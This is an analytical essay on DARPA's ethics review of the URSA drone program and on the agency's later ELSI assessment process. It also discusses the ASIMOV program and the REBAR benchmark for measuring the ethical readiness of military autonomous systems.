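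No critic seems to have published a detailed assessment of URSA's ethics review, but several have criticized DARPA or military AI more generally. The Regulatory Review's *Does DARPA’s Legal Structure Lead to Ethical Lapses?* reported concerns that the agency's freedom from close supervision creates ethical risks and that its procedures for assessing them are inadequate.

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) makes a criticism that applies more directly. The paper studies thousands of US military calls for research proposals and describes a recurring pattern it calls the "one small problem" caveat, in which the military praises a technology's progress, admits that a problem remains, and uses the problem to justify more research. NEED looks much like this. DARPA did not know how to probe people without angering them, so it funded more research on probing them.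 Looking for research gaps is a sensible part of early review, but reviewers who do only that will always recommend another study and never recommend stopping.

Critics also dispute the program's aim. Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, argued that US claims of precision in counterterrorism strikes are false and that the military is investing in further automation regardless. Anyone who doubts that software can infer intent from behavior has reason to worry that a better interface could lead soldiers to trust conclusions that are still unreliable. The reply is that soldiers will patrol cities with or without URSA, and a display that shows uncertainty is safer than one that hides it. That is a good argument for improving the display, but it does not show that the Pentagon should build the system.

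The system's uses could also expand beyond the ones its advisers considered. Col. Jonathan Bennett of the 290th Military Police Brigade reported that DARPA demonstrated URSA to military police leaders on April 12, 2023, about a year after the scheduled end of field testing. He wrote that they were "highly impressed," but gave no performance figures. They considered using the technology for detention operations and guarding areas, and discussed with DARPA whether to test it in training exercises. A detainee cannot obey a drone's order to go home, so his response to a warning means something different from that of a person in the street. Advice about patrols would not settle whether such a use was acceptable, but officers might assume that an "ethical" system had already been judged acceptable for it.

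Crootof argued that some accidents will happen however carefully people develop a weapon or a sensor, and that the law often leaves the victims with nothing. If nobody acted willfully, there may be no one to prosecute, and if the armed forces broke no rule, the state owes no compensation. She therefore wanted designers to accept moral responsibility for their choices and governments to create a way to compensate all civilians harmed in war, including those harmed lawfully. Her proposal answers the fear that ethics review will replace accountability, provided that governments set up such a scheme. But compensation might not reach people whom URSA had only frightened, and it would come too late to affect the decision about whether drones should question them at all.

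## DARPA's public account and the agency-wide process that followed

DARPA's account of URSA's ethics review consists of a few short statements. On the program page, DARPA promises that humans "will make the final decision" on whether to escalate or reduce the response to a perceived threat. The page does not mention the advisers. The promise covers only the choice of response, and the software would have done much of the work of perceiving the threat.

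In a March 2019 interview with Defense One, Root said URSA was "the first time we've considered this program approach" and called the early analysis "absolutely essential."

DARPA returned to the subject in 2024 with two podcast episodes. The first, *Introducing ELSI* (2024), argued generally that considering ethical, legal and societal implications can improve research by exposing unknowns early. The second, in May, presented URSA, Safe Genes and In the Moment as examples of how to do this. According to the episode page, outside experts had advised all three programs "throughout the program lifecycle."

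DARPA lists the episode at 28 minutes, or about nine for each program. There appears to be no public transcript. The notes, DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024), restate URSA's purpose but leave out what the advisers recommended and what the developers changed. That July, Crootof told Frazier and colleagues she thought DARPA would release a podcast in which the developers explained how the advice had helped them. She may have meant this episode, although it was already out.

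The three programs also used ethics advice for different purposes. Safe Genes developed ways to control and reverse genome editing, including gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. In the Moment asks whether people would trust software to make decisions in battlefield triage if it reflected the values of humans they trust. Because that research is about values, its developers could hardly do without ethical advice. URSA is the better test of whether advisers can influence engineers, because its developers could have built a working system without such advice. But URSA left the least evidence of the three. DARPA's notes list no publications from URSA and four from Safe Genes, including codes of ethics and a study of how to introduce gene drives to lay audiences.

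DARPA's call for proposals for a later program, ASIMOV, may also refer to URSA. It linked "higher performance" in recent programs to "military operational values," DARPA's term for the principles that guide military personnel. This resembles Crootof's story that the winning team was the one that took the most advice. If DARPA was relying on that story, it treated the success of one team out of three as an established finding.

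### Whether URSA was the first

Root's claim to be first is too broad. In 2010 DARPA asked the National Academies, nonprofit institutions that advise the US government on science, for a framework for handling ethical, legal and societal issues in national security research. The Academies' National Research Council delivered it in 2014. According to a commentary in InsideSources, DARPA paid for the report, which recommended screening projects at the start, engaging the public and watching for new issues as research went on. It also advised agencies to train their managers, build up outside expertise and make someone clearly accountable. DARPA's deputy director, Steven Walker, attended a workshop on how to put the recommendations into practice.

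Four years before it announced URSA, DARPA had paid for advice to do early and repeated ethics review. Root may have meant that nobody at the agency had yet followed that advice. The Safe Genes program makes even that doubtful, because DARPA was describing it in public by 2017 and now says that outside experts advised it throughout. However, "throughout" might not include the months before DARPA hired the researchers, and Root's "we" might have meant only his own office, which builds military hardware. URSA may well have been the first DARPA program on military autonomy to consult ethicists before it had any developers, though no public source confirms this narrower claim.

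Neither program gave DARPA a standing procedure. In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, the Congressional Research Service listed how DARPA brings ethical, legal and social considerations into its projects as a question Congress might want to examine.

### One conversation for every program

DARPA began to build such a procedure in 2023. That May it published *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI*, asking outside experts for ideas. It was already advertising a one-year pilot post, described in DARPA's *Visiting Scholar*, for someone who studies these questions. Crootof took the job around the start of 2024. DARPA's director, Stefanie Tompkins, called 2024 the "Year of ELSI."

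DARPA could not simply have given every program a group like URSA's. The agency starts about 50 programs a year. If each lasted three years and had its own group meeting quarterly, DARPA would have about 150 groups holding 600 meetings a year. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, estimated in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that about 70% of the agency's programs involved AI or autonomy.

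Crootof instead designed an "ELSI assessment," a recorded conversation that was to take place for every program while it was taking shape. As she described it to Frazier and colleagues, an adviser, either Crootof or an outside specialist, first makes sure they understand the problem and the proposed solutions. The adviser and the program's staff then discuss issues that will arise while the program runs. For example, a team developing a medical wearable can plan for regulatory approval from the start.

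Next they consider what would happen if the program met all its technical goals. For the near term, they identify who would deploy the technology, who would use it, and whom it would affect. For the long term, they consider how it might change military strategy, what countermeasures adversaries might develop, and what training and supplies the technology would require.

At the end of the conversation, the adviser makes recommendations. The adviser may suggest that the program's manager consult a lawyer, bring in different partners, or set up a workshop or standing group with people whom the technology would affect. The adviser can also propose new metrics, the targets that developers must meet to stay in the program for its next phase. Proposing metrics may be the most powerful kind of recommendation, because developers have to design for them. If a technology would be widely useful, for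 instance, DARPA could make a low price one of the targets.

Crootof also published a list of questions for these conversations. They cover likely sources of error, foreseeable misuse, and who would benefit and who would bear the risks. They also cover the benefits and risks of creating the technology and of not creating it, and how far these differ from those of existing methods.

For URSA, answering those two questions would have meant comparing drone probes with foot patrols before DARPA committed to the probes. The advisers may have done this, but nothing public shows that they did. However, a single early conversation could not have covered a display that did not exist yet, whereas URSA's quarterly meetings could discuss it once it did.

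Like Daniels and Williams, Crootof called for review "early and often." She told Frazier and colleagues that if people filled in a worksheet, checked a box and considered the job done, "that would be a failure." Her larger aim was for managers, engineers and developers to keep raising ethical, legal and societal questions themselves.

DARPA's staffing makes this hard because managers and scholars soon move on, and a worksheet is much easier to pass on than a habit of asking awkward questions. Crootof saw the turnover as a strength, since newcomers bring fresh ideas and her successor could drop whatever was not working. But if her successor were less interested in the subject, or if she had no successor, DARPA might be left with only the worksheet.

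The assessment shares two weaknesses with URSA's review. No public source suggests that a program needs the adviser's approval to go ahead, and the records stay inside the agency. Crootof could not discuss most of the programs she had worked on because DARPA had not yet decided whether to start them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many assessments changed a program, or whether any stopped one. Tompkins told DefenseScoop (*DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI*, 2024) that programs should also give policymakers enough information to avoid the extremes of accepting a technology as it is or banning it.

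### A proposal to add probabilities

Crootof's questions cover what could happen but not how likely it is. In *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), its reply to DARPA's request that year, the think tank Institute for Progress had proposed that DARPA first consult a wide range of people to identify risks, then have forecasters assign probabilities to them. The forecasters would estimate, for example, the chance that an adversary would misuse, steal or copy a technology within a given period, and how much damage would follow.

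Most forecasts would cover short periods, so that DARPA could check them while the forecasters still worked there and learn whose judgment to trust on longer-term questions. The institute cited research in which an hour of training improved accuracy by about 14% over a year. It suggested that an in-house team, DARPA's Tech Council or the program managers could make the forecasts, but warned that managers might feel pressure to play down the risks of their own projects.

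For URSA, a useful forecast would have been the share of harmless people the software would wrongly flag in its first field test. Root could have checked it within the program, and a large error would have given him reason to distrust the team's other estimates. It would have been much harder to check a forecast of how much resentment the drones would cause in a real city, where no test was planned. A process built on forecasts that can be checked quickly could draw attention toward errors in the software and away from harm to the public. There is no public sign that DARPA adopted the proposal.

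### The scholar's post after 2024

By mid-2024 the process was growing. The advertisement for DARPA's next Visiting Scholar mentioned "ELSI Advisors" and an "ELSI Facilitator," roles that the first advertisement had not included. Crootof said in July that DARPA was interviewing candidates to start in January 2025.

There appears to be no public record of anyone getting the job. Tompkins has since left the director's post, and Stephen Winchell, a former chief engineer of Project Maven, the Pentagon's algorithmic warfare team, became director on May 20, 2025 (DARPA, 2025). In Autonomy Global's *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?*, he described leaders who examine whether each project moves fast enough and takes the right kind of risk. He summarized the approach as "Moving at speed and focused on the warfighter," which doesn't mention ethical risk, though the examination could include it.

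DARPA seems to have published nothing in 2025 or 2026 on whether the post or the agency-wide assessments still exist. The post may well have lapsed, since DARPA publicized its first scholar widely and an academic who won such a position would normally announce it. The silence is weaker evidence about the assessments, which were always internal and could continue without any public record.

Individual programs continued to receive ELSI advice after the podcast about URSA. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), an episode about the In the Moment program, featured that program's developers and ELSI advisers. They included people from SoarTech and Kitware, which had built URSA, and from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had hosted URSA's advisers. DARPA can therefore call on experienced people, but a small circle of organizations, all working for the agency, does much of this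 work.

### Measuring ethical behavior

ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to produce a test for many systems, whereas URSA's advisers made recommendations about one. According to DARPA (2024), the program develops benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it, but does not build weapons or the software that controls them.

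DARPA gave contracts to seven organizations, including Kitware, Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. The university's partners at Arizona State University described their part in ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). ASIMOV has its own ELSI advisory group. The program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, was as frank about the odds of success as Root had been: "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

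Deciding what to measure is part of the difficulty. ASIMOV treats following the commander's intent as a key part of its work, but a commander can intend something wrong. A machine that faithfully carried out a bad order would score well on obedience and badly on ethics, so a single score combining the two could be misleading.

Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) presented a benchmark of this kind in *REBAR*. They credited DARPA with funding the work but did not name the program, which was almost certainly ASIMOV. The team included staff from Kitware and the simulation company Duality AI, which had announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV (Duality AI, 2025).

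REBAR starts from the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 recommendation that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The researchers broke these five principles down in stages into 135 things a computer can check in a simulation, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. A language model turns a written scenario into settings for the simulator, which then runs many variations.

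REBAR rates the difficulty of each check from 0 to 100, based on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. The easiest condition sets the rating, so a check flown in light rain gets a low rating even if the drone was also flying high. A drone scores roughly the check's difficulty if it passes and zero if it fails. To combine several checks, REBAR takes the lowest score among those the drone passed and separately reports the share of checks passed as "confidence".

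Under this rule, a system's score can rise when it fails a check, as one of the paper's examples shows. A system passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and gets a combined score of 30 with 100% confidence. In a second run it fails the easiest check, and its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to about 67%. An official who looked only at the score would think the system had improved.

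The researchers tried REBAR on a simulated drone that searched for military equipment such as a mobile radar, using 215 configurations. The drone recognized civilians, enemy forces and other objects well, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near civilian bystanders when it should not have, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues concluded that the drone should not operate where bystanders are likely.

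The result matters for a system like URSA because it separates recognizing civilians from taking them into account when acting, two abilities that are easy to confuse. The drone could do the first and still fail at the second, so better recognition software would not have fixed the problem. The finding comes from one simple search program in a simulator, so it is not an estimate of how real military drones behave, but it shows that a benchmark can expose a failure that a high rate of mission success would hide.

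REBAR would have covered only part of URSA's problem. It tested the drone's software but not how a soldier responded to the drone's reports, so it could not show whether a display encouraged the soldier to shoot. Its difficulty ratings also depend heavily on how hard things are to see. With ratings like those in the paper, a man who stays in the street on a clear day to look after an injured relative would count as an easy case. Users can rewrite the ratings to suit a mission, but then two users could give the same drone different scores.
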